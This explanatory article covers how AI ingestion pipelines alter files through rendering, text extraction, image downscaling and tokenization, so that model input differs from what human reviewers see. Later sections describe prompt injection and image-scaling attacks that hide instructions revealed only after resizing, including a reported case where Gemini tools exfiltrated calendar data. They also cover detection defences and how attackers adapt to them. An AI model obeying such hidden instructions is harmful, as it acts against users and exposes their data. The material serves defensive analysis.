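# Differences between what human reviewers see and what AI models receive as input

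## What happens to a file before a model reads it

Large language models, the programs behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, work on sequences of numbers, so other software has to convert a PDF or photograph before a model can read it. That software unpacks, redraws, shrinks and rearranges the file's contents. A person who opens the same file sees the output of different software, usually a PDF viewer or a web browser. The two results are normally close but rarely identical, and the differences matter when someone checks a file and then relies on a model to act on it.

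The *source file* is the stored bytes, before any software has interpreted them. The *human view* is what a person sees when an ordinary viewer displays those bytes. The *model input* is the data that enters the model, and the *ingestion pipeline* is all the software that turns a source file into model input. A difference between the human view and the model input is a *divergence* if it could change the outcome of the task. For example, a total that comes through as 34.50 instead of 84.50 would qualify, but a slightly blurred company logo usually would not.

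An employee might send her company an expense claim as a PDF. The first page has a typed request for 84.50 euros for dinner with a client, and the second has a photograph of the restaurant's receipt, 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. A manager reads the request, looks at the receipt and approves the claim. The company then gives the same PDF to a model, which checks the claim against the travel policy.

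### Decoding, rendering and text extraction

The photograph is stored in compressed form, probably as a JPEG. Decoding unpacks it into pixels, the small coloured squares that make up a digital image. Each pixel is three numbers (its amounts of red, green and blue), so the receipt's 12 million pixels come to 36 million numbers. A phone also stores metadata with a picture, such as the time, the place and which way up the camera was. Decoding software may use the orientation to turn the picture upright, but the model doesn't receive the rest. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, its guide to image input, Claude receives no metadata from images, and OpenAI lists file names and metadata among the things its models do not process. A manager who looks up the date stored with the photograph therefore has evidence that the model lacks.

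Decoding the typed note yields code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. A capital A is 65, and the euro sign is 8,364. A font supplies the shapes that people read, called glyphs. Text-processing software reads the code points themselves. Two different code points can have glyphs that look the same, and some code points have no visible glyph.

A PDF page is essentially a list of instructions for drawing glyphs and images. Most PDFs with typed text also record which code points the glyphs stand for, which lets a reader search or copy the text. This machine-readable text is the *text layer*. Software can read the page in two ways. Rendering follows the drawing instructions to produce a picture of the page. It keeps layout, colour, stamps and signatures, but loses any detail finer than the chosen resolution. Text extraction reads only the text layer. It keeps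 the characters but loses their size and colour, usually their position, and every picture on the page. It may also add a reading order, which the software has to guess when the page has columns or tables.

All three companies use both methods in their APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to a model. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes a system that converts each page into an image and supplies it with the page's extracted text. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same combination for its models that accept images, and Google's *Document understanding* describes it for the Gemini 3 generation. The model therefore receives the employee's note as both an image and text, and the PDF format does not require the two to match.

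The receipt has no text layer because a photograph contains only pixels. Optical character recognition (OCR) software can add one by finding letter shapes in the image and writing out the matching code points. The added text was never in the source file and may contain mistakes. Current models can read print directly from an image, so OCR is optional. Google's *Document understanding*, in the edition for its business cloud service Vertex AI, lists OCR for scanned PDFs as "Not used by default".

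Whether the model receives the receipt image can depend on the file's format, its length and the user's subscription. If the employee had sent a Word document, OpenAI's API would have extracted the text and left out embedded images. The Claude app does the same with documents other than PDFs. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* says the app analyses pictures and charts in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but processes only the text of PDFs from 101 to 1,000 pages. If an accountant merged a month of claims into one 120-page PDF, the model would receive none of the photographed receipts. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT reads PDFs visually for Enterprise customers, but extracts the text and discards the images on all other plans. In each case, the manager still sees the receipt when opening the file in an ordinary viewer.

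OpenAI's API parses at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet and adds a model-written summary. The model's input therefore includes a description that does not appear in the file.

### What size the receipt has on arrival

Models that accept images process them in square blocks of pixels, called patches. In Claude's case a patch measures 28 × 28 pixels and counts as one visual token, so the number of tokens for an image is

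⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. At full size the receipt would need 143 × 108 = 15,444 tokens. Anthropic caps an image at 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side for Claude 4.7 and later models, and at 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels for all others. The API shrinks anything larger. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact rule, with code: the software finds the largest size that keeps the picture's proportions and satisfies both limits.

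For the receipt on a current model, that size is 2,212 × 1,659 pixels, or 79 × 60 = 4,740 tokens. One more pixel of width would start an eightieth column of patches and raise the total to 4,800, which is over the cap. The software then adds 21 rows of blank pixels at the bottom to fill the last row of patches. The software shrinks the image by *resampling*, which means computing a new, smaller set of pixels from the existing ones, typically by blending several old pixels into each new one. Fine detail can change or vanish as a result.

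OpenAI's patches measure 32 × 32 pixels, and its rules vary more from model to model. GPT-6 Astra takes the receipt at full size by default, because the receipt needs 125 × 94 = 11,750 patches and OpenAI rejects only images above 30,000. Developers can instead select the "high" detail setting, which is lower than the default and caps an image at 2,500 patches. Older models such as GPT-4o fit the image into a 2,048-pixel square, then reduce its shorter side to 768 pixels. Google's *Media resolution* gives a default of 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 but no pixel dimensions, so nobody can work out the receipt's size from the documentation.

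| Model and setting | Receipt as received (pixels) | Share of original pixels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,000 × 3,000 | 100% | 14,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1,824 × 1,368 | 21% | about 2,940 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 31% | 4,740 |
| Other Claude models | 1,269 × 952 | 10% | 1,564 |
| GPT-4o | 1,024 × 768 | 7% | 765 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | not published | not published | about 1,120 |

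A printed digit 40 pixels tall in the original photograph shrinks to about 22 pixels in the image a current Claude model receives, 13 for an older Claude model and 10 for GPT-4o. OpenAI bills GPT-6 Astra's patches at 1.2 tokens each.

These figures also go out of date quickly. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide gave GPT-5.2 a budget of 1,536 patches, which would have reduced the receipt to 1,408 × 1,056 pixels. The current edition gives the same model 6,144 patches and a maximum side of 2,048 pixels, so the receipt now comes out at 2,048 × 1,536. According to the documentation, the same file sent to a model of the same name now produces more than twice as many pixels as before.

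The table's figures apply to a photograph attached as a separate file. In the expense claim, the photograph sits on a PDF page, and the pipeline renders and resizes the whole page. Anthropic notes that its servers render PDF pages at dimensions the customer does not control. If the ordinary image limits then apply, an upright A4 page can have at most about 1,620 × 2,300 pixels on a current Claude model. A receipt that spans the full width of that page gets roughly 1,620 × 1,215 pixels, a sixth of what the phone recorded, and any margin reduces the figure further. Google scales large pages down to fit 3,072 × 3,072 pixels and small ones up to 768 × 768, which adds pixels but no detail. Its default allowance is 560 tokens per page, half that of a separate image. OpenAI's API defaults to high detail for page images from GPT-5.6 onward and to low detail on earlier models.

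Video loses far more. According to Google's documentation, Gemini's standard mode takes one frame per second, reduces the sound to a single channel at 1 kilobit per second and adds a timestamp every second. If a phone video was recorded at 30 frames per second, the model receives only one frame in every 30. Several recent Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model selects which stretches of transcript, sound or picture to load, so two people who ask different questions about the same video can get answers based on different parts of it. Claude's image input uses only the first frame of an animated image.

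### Prompt assembly and tokenization

Once the text and images are ready, the pipeline combines them into a single prompt. For the expense claim, this would typically contain the company's standing instructions ("check claims against the following policy"), the policy itself, the extracted text of the note, the page images, and markers that separate one part from the next. The manager never sees most of this when opening the PDF. Assembly can also leave out parts of the document. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and an application may trim a long document to fit, or hold back part of it and fetch passages only when they match a search. OpenAI says ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, stores some of a document's text for search.

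The company's instructions and the employee's note reach the model in one sequence, so the model has to infer from context and markers which parts carry authority. This creates a security risk. If the note contained a sentence telling the model to approve the claim, the model might follow it. This is *prompt injection*, in which instructions are placed in material a model reads and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. A manager can catch such a sentence only if it appears in the human view.

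Tokenization is the last step. A token is a numbered piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and each model family has a fixed list of them. The tokenizer cuts the prompt into pieces from that list and replaces each piece with its number. "Reimbursement" might become two or three tokens, and an amount such as 84.50 might become several. For ordinary text, this step usually drops nothing, since software can turn the numbers back into the same characters. Images go through a similar process, which turns patches of the image into lists of numbers and places them among the text tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* states that all input to its API is tokenized, including images.

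### Why the steps exist and why few people see the result

The most obvious reason for resizing is cost. At Anthropic's quoted price for Claude Opus 5.5, four dollars per million input tokens, the resized receipt costs 1.9 cents to process. At full size, if the model accepted it, the receipt would cost 6.2 cents, and the additional tokens would also take longer to process. The extra detail often adds little. Google advises that quality for PDFs typically levels off at the medium setting, and that a higher setting rarely improves text recognition in standard documents. A crumpled receipt in faint print may well not be a standard document.

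The other reasons for changing a file are technical. The part of a model that handles images accepts only whole patches, up to a maximum number, so the pipeline has to shrink and pad images of arbitrary shape. People also store documents in dozens of formats, which the pipeline reduces to text and images, the two kinds of material a model can use.

Nearly all of this happens on the provider's servers after the upload. The employee and the manager keep the original file, and the model's answer doesn't include the resized image or the extracted text. Claude's API does return a count of input tokens to the developer, which gives a rough indication of the image's size but doesn't show the image. By default, the API resizes oversized images without warning. Developers can set it to reject an individual oversized image with an error message instead, but this setting doesn't cover PDF pages. The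 API always rejects oversized screenshots that Claude uses to operate a computer, because a click computed on a shrunken image would land in the wrong place on the real screen.

The usual integrity check, comparing file hashes, also can't verify what the model receives. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from exact content, so changing a single pixel or code point produces a different one. If the manager's PDF and the uploaded PDF have the same hash, the manager and the model started from the same file. But the model works on a new set of pixels made from that file, which has a different hash, and the manager has no copy of those pixels to compare.

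## When the human view and the model input differ in a way that matters

Most differences between the manager's PDF and the model input don't affect the expense claim, so a definition of divergence has to pick out the few that do. Liu and Ming (2026) do this for PDFs in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* by comparing claims instead of pixels or characters. A claim here is any statement a reader could take from the document, such as "the dinner cost 84.50 euros".

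### Soundness, completeness and materiality

For a document D, V(D) is the set of claims visible to a person, and X(D) is the set of claims in the text that extraction software passes to the model. X(D) is sound if it contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it, and complete if it keeps every claim in V(D) whose loss would change the outcome of the task.

A claim is material if including, omitting or contradicting it changes the result. In Liu and Ming's experiments, the result was either the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. Whether a claim is material therefore depends on the task. The restaurant's phone number is irrelevant when the model checks an expense claim against the travel policy, but it matters if the model has to call the restaurant to confirm the booking.

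Both conditions also apply to formats other than PDF. For a photograph, V(D) contains what a person can learn from the displayed picture, such as the total, the date or the presence of a signature. For an app, it contains what the screen shows. X(D) then becomes the set of claims that a careful reader could recover from the whole model input, including text and images. This definition excludes the model's own reading mistakes. If the page image shows 84.50 but the extracted text has 34.50, X(D) contains both figures, so completeness holds but soundness fails, and the model has to choose between the two figures.

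In symbols, let A(q, V) be the answer a careful reader would give to task q from the human view, and let d be one or more of the differences between V(D) and X(D). Those differences are material if

A(q, V) ≠ A(q, V with d applied)

and a divergence exists if any such d is material. It takes tests of single differences and of combinations to find them all. Two errors can hide each other: if the pipeline turned 84.50 into 34.50 and a printed limit of 75 euros into 25, the claim would be over the limit either way. Other errors do harm only together. The amount appears in the typed note and on the receipt, so the model can afford to lose one copy but not both.

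### Four forms of divergence

The expense claim could go wrong in any of these ways. The last row supposes that the employee also claimed for a taxi.

| Form | What the manager sees | What the model receives | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | A request for 84.50 euros | The request, plus a line left over from an earlier draft: "approved in advance by the finance director" | Soundness |
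| Omission | A stamp across the note: "already reimbursed" | The extracted text, without the stamp | Completeness |
| Substitution | A receipt total of 84.50 | OCR text with a total of 34.50 | Both |
| Reordering | Dinner 84.50, taxi 22.00 | Dinner 22.00, taxi 84.50 | Both |

Reordering is the hardest difference to spot because the model still receives every word and number on the page, so a reviewer who compared the two word lists would find nothing wrong.

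Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, arrived at much the same list for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li's checking software reports hidden content that reaches the model, visible content that doesn't, formatting mismatches and reordering. In a typical formatting mismatch, a spreadsheet cell stores 1,000,000 but Excel displays $1,000 because the cell uses a common number format that shows figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extraction programs that Li tested output the stored 1,000,000.

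Many ordinary files contain features that can cause such mismatches. In a sample of 2,229 Office files from public collections, Li found number formats that materially changed a displayed value in 7% of spreadsheets, and hidden text in 7% of Word documents. About 56% of the Word documents had a footer, which several extraction programs skip, and 71% of the presentations had speaker notes, which many programs read although a slide show doesn't display them. These percentages count possible causes of a mismatch. A footer causes one only if the pipeline drops it and the task depends on its contents, and many footers hold little more than a page number.

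Addition and omission also occur on app screens. AI agents that operate a phone often read its accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, fields and labels that exists mainly for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind people. According to *Not an A11y* (2026), the tree can add interface text that the screen does not show. Omission looks more common. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none in a recent collection of app screens. For input controls the figure was 73%, or 69% if hint text counts as a name. An agent that relies on the tree alone can miss what those elements are for, even when a sighted user would recognise them at once.

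### Similar failures with other causes

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model's input differed from what the human saw. One way to check is to give the model an accurate copy of the human view and ask again.

Li tested four misleading Office documents on three models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Each model answered a question about each document ten times from ordinary extracted text and ten times from the text of a clean version with the same visible content. Every answer from the ordinary text contradicted the human view, while every answer from the clean text agreed with it. Claude Opus 5.5 checked an inflated total against the line items, but the extractor had left both unscaled, so they matched and the check did not reveal the error.

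Li also tested finished products in October 2026, and the results varied widely between products from the same company. Anthropic's Claude chat assistant adopted the misleading reading in 80% of trials, and its programming agent, Claude Code, did so in 24%. Google's Gemini assistant adopted it in every trial, and its programming agent, Antigravity, did so in 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the files and inspected their parts. OpenAI's agent Codex mostly relied on standard extraction and adopted the misleading reading in 82% of trials. Li used few documents and gave the assistants and agents different prompts, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday files. The gaps still suggest that the ingestion pipeline contributed more to the errors than the model did.

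Plain model error is a mistake the model makes on faithful input, such as receiving 84.50 and reporting 48.50. With images, it can be hard to distinguish from a loss of detail in the input. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured the smallest print that seven models could read, using random five-character codes on plain grey images. They point out that users who don't know a service's resizing rules can't tell whether the model or the shrinking caused a wrong answer. The smallest print that the open model Qwen3.8-27B could read grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the images got larger, although the service running it passed all of those images on at full size. Because the model received the full detail, this was model error rather than a divergence between the human view and the model input.

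Adversarial examples are pictures with small, calculated changes that people overlook but that lead a model to a wrong conclusion. They count as model errors because the person and the model have the same pixels and interpret them differently. A picture counts as a divergence only if the pipeline itself changes the content, for instance if a receipt shows a different total after resampling.

Visible prompt injection is also a separate problem, because the manager can read the instruction and object to it. Liu and Ming leave this case out of their study. An instruction that appears only in the model input is both a prompt injection and an addition. But most divergences involve no instruction. A total of 34.50 contains no command, so software that searches documents for suspicious commands will pass it.

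Two other failures can lead the manager to approve something different from what the model processes, or from what the manager believes the file contains. One is inattention, such as never opening the second page. The other is a change to the file after review, which results in two source files with different hashes, whereas a divergence can occur with a single file.

### Hard cases

Alternative text, or alt text, is a written description that an author attaches to an image for people who can't see it. Li counts it as invisible because Office programs don't show it in their default view, so a model that reads it receives something the manager did not see. But accessibility rules require alt text, so it would be unreasonable to treat all of it as a divergence. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, asks in *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* for a text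 alternative that serves "the equivalent purpose". The test in W3C's *Image Alternatives* is to hide the image, put the text in its place and check that the meaning is substantively the same.

Alt text that passes this test adds no claim, so it is not a divergence. It can fail if the employee replaces the photograph with another receipt but leaves the old description, because the model may then get the wrong total. W3C lists such stale descriptions among its common failures. The right wording also depends on context. "Restaurant receipt" might do for a picture in a staff newsletter, but in an expense claim it leaves out the amount, which is an omission if the model receives only the description. If the manager is blind and uses a screen reader, the alt text is the human view, and a model that receives the photograph has information the manager lacks.

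A legible footnote that nobody reads is easier to classify. It belongs to V(D), which covers what the viewer displays, whether or not anyone notices it. If the pipeline drops a footnote saying that the client paid half the bill, that is an omission, even if the manager skipped it too. If the footnote reaches the model and only the manager overlooks it, the cause is inattention. Legibility is harder to define. Li's software, which rebuilds the human view of an Office file from the format's published rules, failed in one test to remove text far too small for anyone to read. Those rules determine whether a passage is marked as hidden, but not whether a person could read it.

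A hybrid image combines the fine detail of one picture with the broad shapes of another, so a viewer sees the first up close and the second from across the room. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, tested eleven models on a related kind of image, using 112 generated scenes with words or objects built into their broad shapes. When asked directly, the models recognised at most about 5% of the hidden words or objects. After software shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models recognised more than 90%. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, saw much smaller gains when they shrank images from the same collection for newer models.

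A model that receives such an image at full size and misses the hidden word has made a recognition error, because all the pixels are there. But if the manager inspected the image at full size and the pipeline shrank it until only the broad shapes remained, the model received a different picture, which is substitution. The reverse could also happen, with the manager seeing only a thumbnail while the model receives the full-size image. The definition gives a clear answer only when the viewing size is specified.

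Loss of resolution is often harmless. A current Claude model receives the receipt with 31% of its original pixels. Vohra and Xu found that, on images of nearly the same size, Claude Haiku 5.5 could read print half the time when the capitals were 8.1 pixels tall in the original. A total printed 40 pixels tall is about five times that height, so the shrinking probably doesn't affect the policy check. A tax number printed 6 pixels tall falls below that threshold. Haiku needed only 4.7 pixels on a small image that wasn't shrunk, so resizing accounts for much of the failure on print between roughly 5 and 8 pixels tall. This is a divergence if the task requires the tax number and the manager can read it by zooming in. Below 5 pixels, the model would struggle with the original too. These thresholds come from crisp black codes on white labels, and a faded receipt would need larger print.

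Dark mode poses a different problem, because V(D) can seem to have two values even when both readers use an ordinary viewer. Suppose the employee emails the claim and adds, in dark grey type, that the bill includes 30 euros of wine. A manager reading on a white background sees the remark, but one whose phone is set to dark mode does not.

### The objection that there is no single human view

What people see depends on their software, screen, eyesight and settings, such as dark mode. A critic could therefore say that there is no single "human view", so differences from it can't be measured. In an example from Li's study, a Word paragraph says "the contract is valid" and a floating text box contains the word "not". Whether a reader sees "the contract is not valid" depends on where the program places the box, so the file alone doesn't determine what they read.

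The usual reply is to name a reference view. Li defines the human view relative to a particular application and its default display: print layout in Word, the sheet in Excel and the slide show in PowerPoint. Designers of digital signatures faced a similar problem. A 2000 draft of the XML Signature standard, which W3C developed with the Internet Engineering Task Force, had a section headed "Only What is 'Seen' Should be Signed". The draft warned that a signature on data was not enough to secure an agreement between people, and that an application for that purpose also had to specify how to render the data.

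For the expense claim, the company could specify the view as both pages of the PDF in Adobe Acrobat on a desktop computer, with zooming allowed, and the question as whether the claim meets the travel policy. The footnote would then matter, but the restaurant's phone number would not. Liu and Ming allow the displayed page and the extracted text to differ, but they want the pipeline to decide which differences are legitimate and to block changes that nobody has checked.

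A company can also use several reference views. Liu and Ming displayed each test document in ten PDF programs and kept it only if none of them showed the claim that was supposed to be hidden. Li's software compares two display programs when a file doesn't fully specify its layout, and flags the passage if their results differ. The two programs agreed on 25 of 26 slide layouts, which suggests serious disagreement may be less common than the objection implies. However, Li built those layouts for the test, and both programs can make the same mistake.

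Judging materiality by the task is harder when nobody knows the task in advance. Liu and Ming could label the material claims because they had written the documents and chosen the questions. A company that stores thousands of files for staff to search later can't do this. It has to treat nearly every claim as material or use general rules. Li's checker uses such rules. For example, it accepts footers as ordinary content and allows whole lines to change order if the words stay the same. It flagged only 5 of 193 harmless Office files, and several of those contained real divergences, such as text outside the visible slide. But because it allows lines to move, it also misses some reorderings that reverse the meaning of a sentence.

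## Images, video and audio: what resampling changes

A current Claude model receives the receipt at 31% of its original pixel count, and GPT-4o receives it at 7%. How much of the content survives also depends on how the program computes the new pixels, and some programs skip most of the original ones.

### Eight pixels reduced to one

Software might have to shrink a row of eight grey pixels to a single pixel. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), seven of the pixels have the value 200, a light grey, and one has the value 0 because a thin black line crosses the row there.

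The quickest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies just one of the eight pixels. If it copies the black pixel, the result is 0 and the whole stretch turns black, but if it copies any other, the result is 200 and the line disappears. Averaging gives (7 × 200 + 0) / 8 = 175, slightly darker than the paper. This value reflects all eight pixels, but eight pixels of 175 would produce the same result.

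Most software falls between these two. It uses a kernel, a rule that sets which original pixels contribute to a new one and with what weight. A bilinear kernel with a fixed width of two averages the two middle pixels of this row. The result is 100 if the line runs through either of them and 200 if it doesn't, so moving the line one pixel sideways can halve the brightness.

In a picture that shrinks eightfold on each side, every new pixel stands for a block of 8 × 8 = 64 old ones. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper limit for the share r of the original pixels that the software uses:

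r ≤ (σₕ × σᵥ) / (βₕ × βᵥ)

Here σ is the width of the kernel in pixels, β is the reduction factor, and h and v stand for horizontal and vertical.

| Method | Kernel width | Pixels used out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear, fixed kernel | 2 | at most 4 |
| Bicubic, fixed kernel | 4 | at most 16 |
| Area averaging | 8 | 64 |

With a fixed kernel, doubling the reduction factor cuts the share of the photograph's pixels that are used to a quarter. Shrinking the receipt photograph to GPT-4o's size reduces each side by a factor of about 3.9, so a fixed bilinear kernel would use at most 26% of the pixels. For a current Claude model, the factor is 1.8 and the limit is above 100%, so the same kernel need not skip any pixels.

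### Aliasing

Skipping pixels can also create patterns that were not in the original, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a shirt in a photograph has stripes that repeat every nine pixels, and the software copies every eighth pixel. Each copy lands one pixel earlier in the stripe cycle than the one before, so it takes nine copies to run through a whole cycle. The small picture then has broad stripes that repeat every 72 pixels of the original. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples can represent a pattern unambiguously only if there are at least two per cycle, so one sample every eight pixels is too few for anything that repeats more often than every 16 pixels.

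The standard precaution, anti-aliasing, is to blur the picture before sampling it, which removes detail too fine for the smaller version. Software usually does this by widening the kernel in proportion to the reduction. The fine stripes still disappear, but they fade to an even grey instead of being replaced by false stripes.

### Small print

Resampling can remove important details from an image even if nobody has tampered with it. In a 64-pixel block of value 200, a one-pixel black dot lowers the average to 197, which is hard to notice. A black line one pixel wide that crosses the block covers eight pixels, lowers the average to 175 and stays faintly visible. Dots therefore vanish before lines do, so a receipt can lose its decimal point and 84.50 can become 8450.

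The decimal point in the receipt's total survives the reduction because the digits are 40 pixels tall and the point is several pixels wide. In print 6 pixels tall, the point may be a single pixel. If that pixel is black, the paper has a grey value of 200 and the software averages by area, the point differs from the paper by at most about 61 grey levels in the current Claude model's image and 13 in GPT-4o's. Thermal paper fades, so the real contrast is often lower. Minus signs, pencil ticks and thin strike-through lines are at risk for the same reason. The manager can zoom in on the original, but enlarging the reduced copy doesn't restore the lost detail.

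### Why the same resize gives different results

Two programs can both offer "bicubic" resizing and produce different pictures. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, compared common software libraries, the ready-made packages that most developers use. Pillow's smooth kernels and those of JAX widen when an image shrinks, and PyTorch's do so with its anti-aliasing option switched on. Scikit-image applies a separate blur beforehand. OpenCV's bicubic and Lanczos kernels keep a fixed width, although its area option covers every pixel. (Lanczos is a wider and more elaborate kernel than bicubic.)

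Developers may not know which of these they are using. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) reports that, among machine-learning frameworks, MXNet's resize function calls OpenCV and Keras shares TensorFlow's. Options with the same name can also differ in how they treat edges and rounding. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image pipelines, notes that one random-crop routine tries up to ten positions and resizes the whole image if none fits.

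Rounding alone can reverse the result of resampling. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) used an artificial 6 × 6 pixel image to magnify the differences between libraries. Nearest-neighbour sampling turned it completely black in Pillow and completely white in OpenCV. The same could happen to the row of eight pixels if one program copied the first pixel and another copied one from the middle. On ordinary photographs the differences are usually too small to see, but the study found they can still make a model less reliable.

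The number of resizing steps also matters. A messaging app, an expense system and the model's provider may each shrink the receipt in turn. Plain averaging gives the same result in one step or several if the blocks line up. The row of eight becomes 100, 200, 200, 200, then 150, 200, and finally 175. Smoother kernels generally give different results. Shocher shrank 50 photographs from 2,047 pixels a side to 255, once directly and once in five steps, and gave both versions to two small image classifiers.

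| Resizing method | Predictions changed, ResNet-18 | Predictions changed, MobileNetV3-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow, Lanczos | 2% | 2% |
| Pillow, bilinear | 17% | 16% |
| OpenCV, bicubic | 29% | 39% |
| Scikit-image, cubic with anti-aliasing | 34% | 44% |

Anti-aliasing evidently does not guarantee consistency. But random noise of the same magnitude changed at least as many predictions in nearly every comparison, so the figures partly reflect how sensitive these classifiers are to any small change. Shocher counted how many predictions changed, not how many were wrong, and the predictions of large current models may well change less often.

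### Deliberate misuse, from 2019 to 2025

Someone who knows which pixels the resizing software will keep can make a picture that shows a different subject when shrunk. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to demonstrate this. Image models of the time accepted one small fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so software had to resize almost every photograph. Baidu's image service gave the label "grey wolf", with 94% confidence, to a picture that people would take for a sheep. Similar pictures misled services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. The method requires no knowledge of the model, because the content changes before the model receives it. This is a clear case of substitution, as defined earlier.

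Quiring and colleagues traced the problem to skipped pixels. When software shrinks an image a lot using a narrow kernel, a small minority of the pixels determines the result, and a viewer is unlikely to notice changes to so few. In a test with 36 people, most pictures manipulated for the fixed-width kernels in OpenCV and TensorFlow passed unnoticed once the reduction exceeded a factor of five per side. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels, participants always spotted the second picture, because so many pixels had to change.

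A robust scaling algorithm should therefore use a kernel that is at least as wide as the reduction factor, so that it skips no pixels, and that weights all pixels equally. Area averaging does both, but it is slower than a narrow kernel, blurs the image, and can leave faint traces of a manipulation in the small picture. Because of these drawbacks, Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter that runs before the resize and replaces each pixel the kernel will use with the median of its neighbourhood. To control a median, an attacker has to alter about half of the neighbourhood, which tends to be visible.

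Later work qualified these results. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, a 2022 follow-up, found most scaling defences ineffective against an attacker who also exploits weaknesses in the model behind the scaler. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), Quiring, Müller and Rieck reliably detected attacks that changed the whole reduced image, even when the attacker knew the detector. They also report strong results for smaller alterations, which matter more for documents because changing one digit is enough to falsify a receipt.

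Large language models gave the problem new consequences because they can follow written instructions and operate other software. In August 2025 the security consultancy Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes pictures containing an instruction that became legible only after the pictures were scaled down. The affected products were Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website, the Gemini API accessed through a separate command-line program, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

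Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, displayed the full-size picture while the model received the reduced one, so even a careful reviewer would have checked the wrong image. The command-line tool showed no picture. In the main demonstration, the Gemini tool sent the user's calendar entries to an outside address. This required both the resizing and a connection to other apps whose default settings approved every action automatically. Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them, show users a preview of the image the model will receive where shrinking is unavoidable, and require confirmation before any sensitive action.

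### Text that a model finds only in the small copy

Trail of Bits showed that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this for VLMs (vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text) in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used 300 pictures with hidden written instructions and four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model described every picture at 512 × 512 pixels and again at a smaller size. A trial counted as a success if only the description of the smaller copy contained the hidden text.

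| Size of small copy (pixels) | Reduction per side | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

The effect therefore occurs mainly when images are severely reduced. Even the smallest version of the receipt worked out earlier has almost 200 times as many pixels as a 64 × 64 thumbnail. The criterion also compares two answers from the same model. The study didn't test whether people could read the text at full size, so it doesn't establish that a reviewer would have missed it.

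Zhao and colleagues also placed the pictures on web pages used by two AI agents, which read the hidden instructions far more often than they appeared to obey them. The agent running on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 68% of cases but acted suspiciously in 4%, and the one on GPT-4o did so in 30% and 3.67%. With the baseline pictures, they acted suspiciously in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases. Over 300 cases, the difference is five or six additional incidents per agent, too few to support a precise estimate.

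Ordinary filters did not help. In a separate test on 100 pictures, the success rate was 68% without protection and 67% to 69% with area averaging, median filtering, blurring, recompression or random masking. Area averaging protects against pictures that rely on skipped pixels, so its failure here suggests that the text lay in broad areas of light and dark, which averaging preserves. The hybrid images discussed earlier work the same way.

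Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three kernels. It rejects the picture if text absent from the large version appears consistently in the small ones. On 70 manipulated pictures, it cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round to adapt. On 40 new pictures, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, but it caught only 27.5% of the pictures instead of 40%. An attacker with more rounds might do better, but the study didn't test that.

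ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the first test or the 40 in the second. Zero out of 70 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 4%, which would be a nuisance in a department that handles thousands of receipts. The detector also has to process ten versions of the image for each check. A company that can send pictures at or near full size would probably gain more from doing that than from using ScaleGuard.

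### Different pictures, identical input

When a resize averages neighbouring pixels, as in the example at the start of this section, a pair of 100 and 100 produces the same value as a pair of 150 and 50. If enough differences cancel out this way, two pictures that people can easily tell apart become identical after the resize.

In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs of this kind in which the difference changes the correct answer to a question. In one pair, a diagram has three marks in one version and two in the other. The researchers compared hashes of everything the model would receive. The two inputs were bit-for-bit identical in all 45 pairs made for three open models, and in none of the 147 control pairs.

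If resampling makes two pictures identical, a model must give the same answer, or the same probability of each answer, for both. Its average accuracy across the two is therefore exactly 50% on a question whose right answer differs between them. Longer reasoning or an instruction to look again can't improve on that. The model needs new information, such as an enlarged crop of the original.

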